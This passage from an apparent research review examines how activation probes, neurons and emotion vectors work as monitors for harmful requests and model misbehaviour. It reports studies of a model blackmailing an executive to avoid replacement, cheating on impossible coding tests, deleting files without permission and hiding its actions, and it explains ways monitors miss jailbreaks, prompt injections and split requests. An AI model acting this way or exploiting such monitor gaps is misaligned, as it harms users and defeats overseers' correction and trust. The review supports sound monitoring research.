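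But the low rate isn't evidence that the probes respond to meaning, because the classifier that counts strings of characters flagged only 0.8% of the same questions. At the thresholds that gave such low rates on XSTest, the probes flagged 69–99% of the legitimate requests in the matched pairs. A false positive rate therefore depends heavily on which harmless prompts the builder tests. This is a reason to count errors on hard negatives separately, as Kramár and colleagues do for Gemini.

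*Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) provides further evidence that activations contain information that word counts don't capture. Sandoval and Topcu trained probes on the activations of safety classifiers (models that label text as safe or unsafe) to predict when a classifier's verdict conflicts with the operator's policy. In six combinations of classifier and dataset, the probes caught 29–81% of the unsafe exchanges that the classifier had passed. Predictors trained in the same way on words and strings of characters caught 7–56%, at least 21 percentage points fewer in every combination.

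This target differs from harmfulness. Unsafe exchanges that a safety classifier has missed probably contain few obvious cues, so detecting them from word counts is harder than separating AdvBench from Alpaca. The test exchanges also came from the same datasets as the training exchanges, so the result doesn't show how well the probes would transfer to other datasets.

### Holding out whole datasets

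Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how well probes transfer across 18 datasets with a total of 105,000 prompts. The datasets include harmful requests, jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules), prompt injections (instructions an attacker hides in material the model processes, such as an email), attempts to extract a password, and ordinary prompts. Fomin trained a probe on all the datasets except one, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset.

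For Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC was 0.996 when the training and test prompts came from the same datasets and 0.912 when the test dataset was new. Across four models, the drop was between 0.080 and 0.165.

More varied training data probably helped Fomin's probes avoid the collapse that Wang and colleagues found. Both studies used the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Wang and colleagues trained each probe on one harmful collection, and the probes caught 15% or 42% of AdvBench, depending on the collection. Fomin trained on every dataset except AdvBench, and detection on AdvBench was 91%. Detection on HarmBench was only 43%. When Fomin left out both AdvBench and HarmBench, detection on the two fell from 71% to 45%, so having a similar dataset in the training data made a large difference.

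An obvious explanation for the remaining drop is that the probes learn to recognise datasets. Six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones, so any cue that identifies one of these datasets also reveals the label. Such cues are easy to find, since a classifier trained to name a prompt's dataset from its activation was right 89% of the time.

To find individual shortcuts, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites each activation as a long list of features, most of them zero. If $w_j$ is the weight of feature $j$ in a probe trained on all the datasets, and $w_j^{(-i)}$ is its weight when dataset $i$ is missing, then the feature's retention is

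$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

If a feature's weight falls from 2 to 0.1 when one dataset is left out, its retention is at most 0.05, which suggests that the feature mattered mainly because of that dataset. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 had a retention below one half, but removing them changed AUROC on new datasets by 0.1 points. Fomin attributes this to other features making up for the loss, and so doesn't claim that these shortcuts cause the drop.

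Fomin also removed the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset. Average accuracy on new datasets fell by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions made almost no difference. If the probes had been relying on dataset identity alone, removing the directions that identify it should have improved transfer, so those directions seem to carry some information about attacks too. The effects on individual datasets varied widely, from a gain of 21 points on one set of email injections to a loss of 34 points on a set of injections in tool outputs. None of the seven remedies Fomin tried raised average accuracy by more than 0.7 points.

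Dataset identity can't be the whole explanation. Some datasets contain many malicious and many harmless prompts, so recognising the dataset doesn't reveal a prompt's label. Performance still dropped by an average of 12.5 points on the five best-mixed datasets.

Some of the drop may have causes other than wording. An attempt to extract a password and a request for help getting a gun illegally have little in common except the label "malicious", so a probe that detects one perfectly could still miss the other. The threshold also matters, since the best value ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across individual datasets.

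The choice of token and layer, which Wang and colleagues only partly explored, had large effects on some datasets, and no setting was best for every dataset. Moving from the last token of the user's message to the last token before the reply raised detection on HarmBench from 43% to 65%, but lowered it on a set of email injections from 71% to 29%. On a dataset of instructions hidden in emails, code and tables, accuracy was 7% at the 20th layer and 63% at the last.

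### Asking the model to classify the prompt

The models in Wang and colleagues' study did well when asked directly about harm, which suggests a way to improve probes. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) added a short instruction after the user's message and gave the probe the activation at the end of that instruction. The system then discards the instruction, so it doesn't affect the reply.

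David and Fomin's main instruction told the model to start its response by classifying the input as malicious or benign. Another instruction used the same format with the labels A and B, without defining them. For comparison, they also tried an unrelated fact about the ocean and a request to read the message carefully. They tested three models on 13 datasets, again holding out whole datasets.

The table shows the change compared with no instruction, in percentage points, for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-12B. David and Fomin don't give detection rates for the unrelated fact.

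| Added text | AUROC, Llama | AUROC, Gemma | Detection at 1% false positives, Llama | Detection at 1% false positives, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated fact | −0.1 | +1.3 | – | – |
| Request to read carefully | −0.4 | +0.6 | −9.1 | +17.3 |
| Classify as A or B | +3.6 | +2.7 | −8.4 | +17.6 |
| Classify as malicious or benign | +3.8 | +3.2 | +19.6 | +24.2 |

On the third model, Qwen3.5-9B, the instructions made little difference to AUROC, which was already high.

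Meaningless labels help, possibly because the added text changes how the model processes the prompt. The text is the same for every prompt, so it can't separate harmful prompts from harmless ones by itself. The probe still learns from examples labelled malicious or benign, and these determine which differences in the activations it uses. David and Fomin leave open whether a request to classify makes many properties of a prompt easier to detect or mainly draws on the model's safety training.

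The result with A and B shows that the better ranking doesn't depend on words such as "malicious" in the instruction. The probe may still not be detecting harm, because any surface cues in the user's prompt remain, and a request to classify could make those easier to detect too. Testing this would take something like Wang and colleagues' rewritten and paraphrased prompts. David and Fomin don't claim that their probe detects harm.

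Labels with equal ranking can differ in how useful they are in a monitor. At a 1% false positive rate, the meaningful labels raised detection on Llama by about 20 points, while the labels A and B lowered it by 8.

The classification request also seems less important for probes that combine scores from many tokens. With a MultiMax probe at one layer of Gemma, AUROC rose from 0.908 without added text to 0.954 with the malicious-or-benign instruction and 0.953 with the fact about the ocean. Some of the benefit may come just from giving the model more tokens after the prompt.

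### Malicious banners on a screen

The same problem arises with images. Some agents operate a computer by processing screenshots, and an attacker can place instructions for them on a web page. Li, Fan and Zhuang (June 2026) tested a probe for such attacks in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, using Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that takes images and text. They added banners with malicious instructions to screenshots from recorded web tasks. The probe separated the altered screenshots from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.998.

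In a planned check, the probe separated screenshots with harmless banners from clean ones with an AUROC of only 0.537, close to guessing, so it didn't seem to be responding to banners in general. But the harmless banners also differed from the malicious ones in colour, length and style, so the probe could still have been responding to those features.

Li and colleagues then tested controls that matched the attacks more closely, with the same position, font and colour on the same screenshots. Gibberish banners with the same number of characters gave an AUROC of 0.998 against clean screenshots, the same as the attacks. The AUROC for attacks against gibberish was 0.489, close to chance. A coloured rectangle without text had much less effect, with an AUROC of 0.691 against clean screenshots.

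Li and colleagues caution that the probe may respond to the density of text on the screen. It may also respond to the visual style of the attacks, since the gibberish imitated their punctuation and capital letters. The test set had only 20 recorded tasks, and the 95% confidence interval for the 0.489 runs from 0.33 to 0.65, so a moderate difference between attacks and gibberish remains possible.

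The content of an instruction may have some effect on the probe's score. The probe separated harmless instructions in matching banners from clean screenshots with an AUROC of 0.993, but it scored the attack higher than the harmless instruction in 18 of the 20 pairs. This comparison used only five different harmless instructions, too few to show whether the probe was responding to malice or to some other difference in the text.

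Li and colleagues also tested attacks hidden in a page's underlying text and in the output of software tools. Separate probes for these reached AUROCs of 0.705 and 0.771, while a classifier using four numbers about each step reached 1.000. One of those numbers was the difference in length from the clean version of the same prompt. That difference is zero for every clean prompt by definition, so the perfect score reflects a weakness in the test and doesn't show what the probes responded to. Comparing the attacks with harmless inserted text of roughly the same length is more informative. Both probes then had an AUROC of about 0.36, so they tended to score the harmless text higher than the attack.

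## Harmful subject matter and the user's intent

Chat models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, so in a typical training set the requests labeled "harmful" are mostly the ones the model refuses. Even a probe that doesn't rely on wording could separate the two groups by detecting that the model is about to refuse, without responding to the subject matter. The user's intent is even harder to detect, because people with very different plans ask about the same subjects.

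### Harmfulness and refusal

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for the two properties at different tokens. Chat software adds a few tokens after the user's last word to mark the end of the user's turn. When the researchers removed these tokens, models refused harmful requests much less often, which suggests that the refusal forms partly at those tokens.

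They then compared activations at the last token of the user's message with activations at the last token before the reply. At each position, the reference groups were the harmful requests that the model refused and the harmless requests that it accepted. The informative cases were the exceptions, where the model accepted a harmful request or refused a harmless one.

| Exception | Last token of the user's message | Last token before the reply |
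|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, accepted | resembles refused harmful requests | resembles accepted harmless requests |
| Harmless request, refused | resembles accepted harmless requests | resembles refused harmful requests |

The activations thus group by harmfulness at the end of the message and by the model's behaviour just before the reply. But Zhao and colleagues point out that the model may instead be misjudging how harmful the exceptions are, in which case the later token would also represent harmfulness, but incorrectly for those prompts.

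The researchers tested this by steering, which means adding a direction to the model's activations. The harmfulness direction runs from the average activation for harmless requests to the average for harmful ones, measured at the end of the user's message. The refusal direction separates refused from accepted requests and is measured just before the reply. Adding either direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone can't distinguish the two. The researchers therefore added the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" to each request and told the model to answer "Certainly" if the prompt could cause harm and "No" otherwise.

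Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer about a request to make a cake from "No" to "Certainly". A direction that merely produced refusals should have left the answer at "No". Steering along the refusal direction did leave it at "No", but this is weaker evidence, because a push towards refusing could produce that word however the model judged the request. In Zhao and colleagues' example about making a bomb, steering along the refusal direction also produced "No", although the correct answer was "Certainly". The refusal direction seems to promote the language of refusal, as they conclude. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two directions was only about 0.1, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no overlap.

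A probe trained on harmful requests that the model refused and harmless ones that it accepted can get a perfect score by detecting refusal instead of harm. In deployment, it would tend to miss harmful requests that the model accepts because of a jailbreak, which are the ones an operator most needs to catch. It would also flag harmless requests that the model refuses by mistake. To prevent this, a builder can include both kinds of request in the training data and label each example by whether the request is harmful.

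Some jailbreaks leave the harmfulness signal largely intact while suppressing the refusal signal. Zhao and colleagues built Latent Guard, a detector that uses the harmfulness signal. On the model Qwen2, it correctly classified 75% of jailbreaks based on persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier with 8 billion parameters. Llama Guard 3 did better on the plain, single-message requests that Llorente-Saguer used. At a 1% false positive rate, it caught 93% of the harmful requests, compared with 58% for Latent Guard.

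Testing on plain requests can also make the refusal position look better for a probe. In Llorente-Saguer's tests of four small chat models, a probe on the last token caught 69% of harmful requests without the chat formatting and 91% with it, at 1% false positives. The formatting adds the tokens where Zhao and colleagues found refusal represented. A probe that detects refusal will do well on a test if the model refuses nearly all the harmful requests in it, so the gain doesn't show that the probe detects harmfulness better.

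### Harm directions in an untrained network

Another way to separate meaning from wording is to apply the same method to a network that has learned almost nothing. Maruyama and Pace built directions for seven kinds of harm at 39 points in the training of Olmo 3 7B, an open model. Even near the start, when the weights were almost random, the directions separated harmful prompts from everyday instructions with a high AUROC. The network had not yet learned about bombs or fraud, so the separation had to come from words or format.

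When a language model rewrote the test prompts in different vocabulary, AUROC at the early checkpoints fell from about 0.9 to between 0.6 and 0.8 for some kinds of harm. AUROC stayed near its maximum for violence and privacy violations, so the rewritten prompts still contained some cue.

Maruyama and Pace also used the prompts from *False Sense of Security* in which a harmless word replaces the dangerous part and the phrasing stays the same. On these prompts, the untrained network was close to chance, and AUROC rose with training. This is better evidence that a trained model's activations contain information about content, because the network had to learn whatever separated the prompts. With the paraphrased versions, scores were again high early in training, since the harmful and harmless prompts now differed in sentence structure.

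The seven directions overlapped but remained distinct, and the one for privacy violations was furthest from the rest. Zhao and colleagues likewise found that harmfulness directions vary more between risk categories than refusal directions do. A probe trained mostly on violence and drugs may therefore work poorly on requests to expose someone's private life, even if it detects the content of its training examples rather than their wording.

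### The high-stakes probe

McKenzie and colleagues built a probe for high-stakes conversations, a broader category than harmful requests because it can include a patient asking about chest pain as well as someone planning a robbery. The probe therefore tests how well a monitor can assess a situation, but provides little evidence about whether it can detect malice.

The training data consisted of about 8,000 examples generated by GPT-4o. When asked directly for high- and low-stakes messages, GPT-4o relied too much on telltale words. McKenzie and colleagues instead had it invent situations first, then write messages for each situation in different tones, lengths and languages. They discarded messages that GPT-4o rated as ambiguous. They also trained a classifier on word counts and removed the messages it classified most easily, such as those in which the word "trivial" revealed the label.

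The six test sets came from elsewhere:

| Test set | Content | Test examples |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH-RLHF | conversations about harm to others | 2,984 |
| Aya Redteaming | attempts in several languages to provoke harmful output | 1,513 |
| ToolACE | tasks that use software tools | 734 |
| MT Samples | medical transcripts | 604 |
| Mental Health | discussions of mental health | 540 |
| MTS Dialog | conversations between doctors and patients | 86 |

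GPT-4o labelled these too, and the researchers again dropped ambiguous cases, which probably made the test easier than live traffic. Human annotators agreed with GPT-4o's labels 86.7% of the time and with one another 77.6% of the time. But a probe trained on GPT-4o's labels may partly learn to reproduce GPT-4o's particular way of classifying high stakes, and this would raise its score on a test that GPT-4o also labelled.

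The best probes ranked conversations about as well as language-model monitors with 8 to 12 billion parameters. At a 1% false positive rate, however, the best probe trailed the best language model by 12 points. Even Llama-3.1-8B, prompted to act as a monitor, caught more cases than the probes at that rate, although its AUROC was lower.

McKenzie and colleagues report that adding 32 labelled examples from the setting where the probe will run raised its average AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94. Adding 256 raised it above 0.97, higher than Llama-3.3-70B acting as a monitor. The comparison isn't quite even, because they didn't give the fine-tuned language models the same extra examples. It is also unclear whether the probe learned what counts as serious in a medical transcript, for example, or just how the serious transcripts in that collection tend to read.

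The researchers also tested the probe on about 100 difficult messages they had written by hand. The false alarm about "emergency exit doors" shows that filtering the training data had not removed the influence of single words. Other words lowered the score. The probe missed messages advocating "responsible money laundering", and phrases such as "minor wound" sometimes reduced the score even when the situation was dangerous. Jokes about serious matters could lower it too.

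In one case, the attention probe missed a request for a signal jammer that the user said was for "research purposes", a justification anyone can type. The word "jammer" scored high, but the probe gave most of the weight to "research" and "purposes", which scored low, so the total stayed below the threshold.

A prompt that asked for a three-day itinerary in Barcelona and then for instructions for harassing people in the street also scored lower than the harassment request should have. This looks more like dilution by pooling than a failure to recognise harassment. The errors suggest that the probe had learned to detect a general impression of seriousness, which depends on tone and reassuring words as well as the likely consequences.

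### Single neurons as detectors

A probe's dependence on labelled examples is one source of these problems. In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested detectors that need no such examples. They used individual neurons, the units that make up part of each layer. When neuron $i$ activates on a token, it adds a fixed vector $d_i$ to the token's vector, scaled by the strength of its activation $a_i$:

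$$x \leftarrow x + a_i(x)\,d_i$$

Training the language model already sets both $a_i$ and $d_i$, so the researcher only has to choose a neuron whose activation will serve as the score. Shone and Dunlap used either an AI agent or a simple similarity search to select neurons, based on the passages that activate each neuron most, automated descriptions of those passages, and what the neuron contributes to the model's output.

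The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Their advantage over keyword search suggests that some neurons respond to more than particular words. It doesn't show whether they respond to the user's intent or only to the subject, since a neuron that activates on descriptions of poisoning could activate on a detective story as well as on a question from someone planning a murder.

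Unlike a probe, a neuron isn't trained on a collection of harmful prompts, so it can't have picked up that collection's punctuation or phrasing, although selecting neurons by their results on the collection could reintroduce the bias. However, a trained classifier can combine thousands of weak signals, which a single neuron can't do. *LLM Safety From Within* presents a trained detector called SIREN, which uses linear probes to find useful neurons and then combines them across layers. SIREN outperformed leading open safety classifiers on several benchmarks with 250 times fewer trained parameters.

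A neuron's effect can also be misleading on its own. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that promotes the word "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An alarm based on that neuron would not distinguish computer security from scripture. Such a neuron is still easy to interpret from its output, and Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled.

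### What text can reveal about intent

A monitor that reliably detects a harmful subject would still need evidence of the user's purpose, which the text often contains. "How do I find out where someone lives?" is an ordinary question from a person organising a school reunion. It is alarming after "she moved to get away from me", which identifies a victim and suggests a likely purpose without any dangerous vocabulary. Schwarz lists the requested action, the user's role, the target and the user's authorisation as details that can change which help is appropriate even when the topic stays the same.

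The order of messages matters too. Someone might ask how a type of lock works, then how to open it without a key, then how to tell whether a neighbour is on holiday. Each question has innocent uses, but the sequence looks like preparation for a burglary. A probe can in principle detect this, because the activations for the last message depend on the earlier ones. Whether a particular probe detects it depends on its training and has to be tested on conversations. Llorente-Saguer tested only single messages, and the paper lists escalation over several turns as untested.

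An agent's actions also provide evidence of the user's intent. If a user asks an agent to "tidy up the server" and then directs it to copy the password file to an outside address, the copying is better evidence of intent than the original request. But an action doesn't always show whose intent it reflects. The agent may be following an instruction that an attacker planted in a file, in which case the user is the victim.

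All this evidence has to be in the text, and a careful user can leave it out. Irregular's *Same Request, Different Outcome*, on when agents should refuse cybersecurity work, warns that users can easily get around policies based on stated intent. They can get around policies that judge each request separately just as easily, by dividing a harmful project into prompts that seem harmless. Irregular proposes a framework based on the content of requests instead.

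### Defenders and attackers with the same request

A user's intent is especially hard to judge in cybersecurity because defenders have to do much of what attackers do. A script that tries leaked passwords on a company's login page can help a tester find employees who have reused a password, or help an intruder get in. Either person could include in the request a claim that they have permission to test the system.

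A monitor that detects harmful subject matter more accurately can still misjudge the user's intent. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) finds that false alarms on experts' conversations about biology, chemistry and similar fields persist even when the training data contains plenty of harmless material from the field. These conversations often use the same terms as harmful requests. The paper proposes a probe that requires evidence from several parts of a text before it raises an alarm. This should reduce false alarms caused by a single sensitive term, but it may not distinguish a vaccine researcher from someone building a weapon, since both may discuss a pathogen at length.

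Comparing closely related requests also makes the task look easier than it is. Schwarz assembled 450 pairs of harmful and legitimate requests on shared topics, and found that a harmful request can score higher than its legitimate counterpart even though scores overlap across pairs. Suppose that deploying malware scores 4 and analysing it scores 3, while writing a fraudulent email scores 2 and writing a training example of one scores 1. The harmful request scores higher in both pairs. But the operator has to use one threshold for everyone, and a threshold low enough to catch the fraudulent email also blocks the malware analyst.

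Two people who send identical text get the same score, as explained earlier, so separating them takes evidence about the sender. Bayes' rule shows how much that evidence can add. Let $L_{\text{text}}$ be how many times more common the text is among people who mean harm than among people who don't, and define $L_{\text{account}}$ in the same way for facts about the account. If the two kinds of evidence are independent given the person's intent, then

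$$\frac{P(\text{harm} \mid \text{text, account})}{P(\text{no harm} \mid \text{text, account})} = \frac{P(\text{harm})}{P(\text{no harm})} \times L_{\text{text}} \times L_{\text{account}}$$

Suppose that one user in 1,000 means harm and that those users are 20 times as likely as others to request the password script.

| What the operator knows | $L_{\text{account}}$ | Chance that the user means harm |
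|---|---|---|
| Only the text | 1 | 2% |
| The user works for a verified security firm with a contract to test this company | 1/10 | 0.2% |
| The account is a day old and linked to several others asking for the same script | 50 | 50% |

An operator who understood the text perfectly would still estimate only a 2% chance that the user intends harm. The account's history can raise or lower that estimate by a large factor.

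A probe can also miss patterns across sessions. Suppose a user asks on Monday how to list the computers on a network, on Wednesday how to test one of them for a known flaw, and on Friday how to move a large archive out without slowing the connection. If each conversation starts without the earlier ones in context, no activation depends on all three requests. The operator can store the probe's scores and compare them across an account, but the evidence then comes from the combination of scores rather than any single one. An authorised tester might produce the same pattern, so the operator may need proof of permission even with a complete history.

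### Intent as the model infers it

A probe might still detect the model's estimate of a user's intent, even though it can't detect the user's plan itself. The model has to estimate what users want in order to answer them well. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this. The researchers trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. The descriptions included traits of the user, such as occupation, that one could infer from the context.

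The best evidence that such estimates affect behaviour comes from Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, 129 questions with two possible answers each, and it got all of them right. When they asked the same questions after a statement suggesting that the user would do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about what guessing would give.

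A feature that marks correct answers was still more active on the correct answer in about 93% of cases, so the model had not simply lost track of the facts. Normally, parts of the model called attention heads carry the letter of that answer forward to the reply. After a harmful statement, a feature associated with refusing and offering an alternative interfered with those heads. Suppressing this feature restored accuracy to 93%. A base model, which had not been trained to act as an assistant, answered every question correctly despite the harmful statements.

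The statement of purpose changes the model's internal state, and that state changes the answer. A probe that tracked this state would detect something close to inferred intent, which a monitor could use when the question alone is harmless. Goel and colleagues present the work as preliminary, but the steering result makes it stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy alone.

The state may, however, represent harmful language rather than a judgement about the user. The features that interact with the refusal feature activate on harmful phrases. When the researchers amplified one of these features on the incorrect answer, so that the model represented that answer as more harmful, accuracy rose to 81%. The mechanism therefore depends at least partly on which words the model represents as harmful. A test could keep the harmful phrase and change the user's purpose, comparing "I want to poison my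 neighbour" with "I want to stop someone who plans to poison my neighbour". If the probe's score stayed the same, it would be tracking the phrase.

Even a probe that passed this test would reproduce the model's mistakes about users' intent. The model infers a different intent when a user adds a false reason or deletes a true one, even though the user's plan stays the same. The monitor could therefore give a higher score to a novelist who explains a murder plot badly than to someone planning a murder who claims to be writing a novel.

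## Emotion representations and persona drift

Some alarms may come from the model's internal state rather than from the request. Researchers have closely studied two such states, representations of emotions and drift away from the assistant character that a chat model acquires in training. An operator might monitor either one as a sign that the model is about to misbehave. Either could also cause errors in a monitor for something else. For example, a probe for cyberattacks might give higher scores when the user is grieving or when a coding session has gone on for hours.

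### Extracting emotion vectors

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for representations of emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless", they had the model write 1,200 short stories, 12 on each of 100 topics. The prompt told the model not to use the word or its direct synonyms, so a story about a desperate character had to convey desperation through actions, dialogue and circumstances.

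The researchers then ran the stories back through the model and averaged the activations from the 50th token of each story onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. If $m_e$ is the average for emotion $e$ and $\bar{m}$ is the average across all the emotions, the emotion vector is

$$v_e = m_e - \bar{m}$$

The subtraction removes whatever the stories have in common. The researchers also removed the main directions along which activations vary in emotionally neutral dialogues, because these sometimes changed the scores for reasons unrelated to emotion. The dot product of $v_e$ with a new activation gives a score for emotion $e$, so each vector works as a linear probe built from averages, like Anthropic's sleeper-agent probe.

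On a large collection of other documents, the vectors scored highest on passages that expressed the corresponding emotion. A stricter check changed one digit of the dose in a prompt where a user reports feeling great after taking Tylenol, a painkiller, and asks for help getting more. When the dose rose from 1,000 mg to a life-threatening 8,000 mg, the score for "terrified" rose in the model's later layers. The vector seems to have responded to the danger of the situation. It can't have been responding to emotional wording, because the user sounds equally cheerful in both versions.

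The vectors also resemble one another in much the way human emotions do. The main direction of variation among them correlated at 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant each emotion is. Sofroniew and colleagues don't find this surprising, since much simpler models of word meaning might show the same pattern. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) reports the pattern in two small open models, with correlations of up to 0.76 and 0.83, so researchers without access to Claude can study emotion vectors too.

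### Steering towards desperation

Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether the vectors affect behaviour by using them to steer the model in two kinds of task. In one, the model acts as a company's email assistant and learns from emails that another system is about to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The researchers used an early version of Sonnet 4.5 in this task because the final version recognised the scenario as a test so readily that it didn't blackmail the executive.

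In the other kind of task, the model has to write code that passes tests no honest solution can pass. For example, it has to add up a list of numbers faster than the programming language allows. The numbers in the tests happen to be evenly spaced, so the model can cheat with a formula that works only for such lists.

The table gives results for one blackmail scenario and for the list-adding task. A steering strength of 0.05 means that the added vector is 5% as long as a typical activation.

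| Steering at strength 0.05 | Blackmail | Cheating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |

Across seven impossible coding tasks, the model cheated about 5% of the time when steered strongly away from "desperate" (strength −0.1) and about 70% of the time when steered equally strongly towards it. These emotion vectors clearly affect behaviour, unlike the direction built from Anthropic's sleeper-agent questions.

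Steering towards "happy" and towards "sad" both reduced blackmail, while steering away from "nervous" increased it, so the effects don't divide simply into those of pleasant and unpleasant emotions. Mild steering towards "angry" also increased blackmail, but with stronger steering the model revealed the affair to the whole company and so lost its leverage.

Steering away from "calm" often left traces in the text, such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." In the list-adding task, steering towards "desperate" led to cheating with no visible sign of emotion. The second result is the best argument for monitoring activations as well as text, but steering makes the case look stronger than it is. Without steering, any desperation the vector detects must come from something in the transcript.

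All of this concerns representations that influence what the model writes, and leaves open whether the model feels anything.

### Whose emotion is it?

A user can be furious while the assistant stays calm, so Sofroniew and colleagues compared emotion scores at the end of the user's message with scores just before the reply. They chose messages in which the user's mood differed from the expected tone of the reply, such as an enthusiastic message about putting all one's retirement savings into a cryptocurrency. The two sets of scores correlated at only 0.11. The scores just before the reply predicted its emotional tone better (a correlation of 0.87) than those at the end of the user's message (0.59).

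The vectors therefore mostly track the emotions of whoever is speaking. The model represents the other speaker's emotions along a separate set of directions, almost at right angles to the first. Neither set is specific to the assistant. Renaming the speakers "Person 1" and "Person 2" produced very similar vectors, and the same vectors respond to characters in fiction. If Claude writes a story about a frightened child, a high score for "afraid" probably reflects the child's fear.

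The scores also follow the current passage more than any lasting mood. The model can attend to earlier tokens whenever they become relevant, so it doesn't need to keep an emotion active at every token. Earlier context still affects the scores, though. In one pair of prompts, a user says that their marriage has been going either "really good" or "really hard" lately, then describes an anniversary party in identical words. In the late layers, the score for "happy" differed between the two prompts throughout the description of the party.

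Sofroniew and colleagues searched for a lasting emotional state by training a classifier on dialogues in which characters sometimes hid their feelings or talked about something else. It picked the right emotion out of 15 in 39–83% of held-out cases, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with 7% for random guessing. But when it was run on ordinary documents, the highest-scoring passages had little discernible emotional content, so it had probably learned peculiarities of its training dialogues. A lasting state could still exist in a form that this method doesn't detect.

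### Desperation as an early warning

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a post that accompanies the paper, proposes using emotion vectors to monitor models. A spike in desperation or panic could trigger closer scrutiny of the model's output. The post suggests that this might work better than a list of specific bad behaviours, because desperation can arise in many situations.

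In the list-adding task, the "desperate" score rose as the model's attempts failed, stayed high while it considered cheating, and fell once the cheat had passed the tests. A monitor could have raised an alarm before the model submitted its answer. In the blackmail scenario, the researchers ran six versions of the prompt 50 times each, and the model blackmailed more often with the versions that produced higher "desperate" scores. Six prompts are too few to estimate how well the score predicts misconduct, and neither result shows how often the score would spike in harmless sessions.

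Emotion scores sometimes spike for harmless reasons. In a blackmail transcript, the "desperate" score jumped when the model read an email in which the executive begged a colleague to keep the affair quiet. It also rose in an ordinary coding session when the model registered that it had used much of its token budget. The "angry" vector activates when the model identifies a request as exploiting problem gamblers, and when it refuses harmful requests, so an alarm for anger would flag some desirable behaviour. Scoring only the model's own tokens would exclude the executive's email, but not a story or role-play that the model writes at the user's request.

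Misconduct can also follow pleasant emotions. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, examines coding sessions in which an early version did something destructive without permission, such as deleting files the user hadn't asked it to delete. Scores for positive emotions were higher than usual just before these actions. Steering towards "peaceful" and "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often, while steering towards frustration or paranoia had the opposite effect. A monitor for desperation alone would tend to miss these cases, and calming the model might make them worse.

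*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) offers an explanation for the conflicting results. The model may represent situations, such as having few options left or a clear way forward, and emotion vectors may respond to these because people describe such situations in emotional language. On this view, finding a way to cheat lowers the "desperate" score because the model is no longer stuck. In one episode from the system card, the scores for "hopeful" and "satisfied" rose as the model presented an incorrect proof.

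This account fits the evidence, but almost any pattern of scores could be described as a change of situation. Peiris also suggests that steering towards calm may change the model's tone without changing what drives its behaviour, but in the blackmail and coding tests it changed the behaviour too.

For operators, the more useful part of Peiris's argument is the proposal to run the emotion vectors on episodes in which the model concealed what it had done, for example by writing code that erased itself. The system card analyses these episodes with other tools and doesn't report emotion scores for them. If the scores were flat, an emotion monitor would miss some of the most worrying behaviour, whichever theory is right.

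Anthropic's large-scale monitoring of Mythos Preview suggests a more modest use for such monitors, which is to help reviewers decide what to read. The company tracked features for concepts such as deception and distress on samples of training transcripts, and flagged any transcript that reached the top 1% of a reference set. It then had to remove groups of transcripts in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction that involved it, and people reviewed the most concerning of the remaining groups. An alarm that interrupts live conversations needs far fewer false positives.

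### The Assistant Axis

Work on a model's character began with single traits. In 2025, Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, directions in the activations for traits such as sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Researchers derive each vector from a description of the trait and can use it to see how further training has changed a model's character. Chen and colleagues also proposed steering with these vectors during training to prevent unwanted changes.

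In January 2026, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, extended the method from traits to whole characters. They instructed three open models, with between 27 and 70 billion parameters, to play 275 roles, including a consultant, a pirate and a ghost. Each model answered 240 questions under five different instructions for each role, which gave 1,200 answers per role. Another language model judged whether each answer was in character, and the researchers averaged the activations over the answers that were. They did the same for the model's normal answers. If $\bar{x}_{\text{assistant}}$ is the average for normal answers and $r_i$ is the average for role $i$ of $R$, the Assistant Axis is

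$$u = \bar{x}_{\text{assistant}} - \frac{1}{R}\sum_{i=1}^{R} r_i$$

An activation's position on the axis is its dot product with $u$. A higher value means the model is closer to its usual assistant character.

To see which conversations move a model along the axis, the researchers had other language models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested models stayed near the assistant end when they helped with coding and writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. The messages with the greatest effect revealed emotional vulnerability, pushed the model to reflect on its own nature, or asked it to write in a particular voice.

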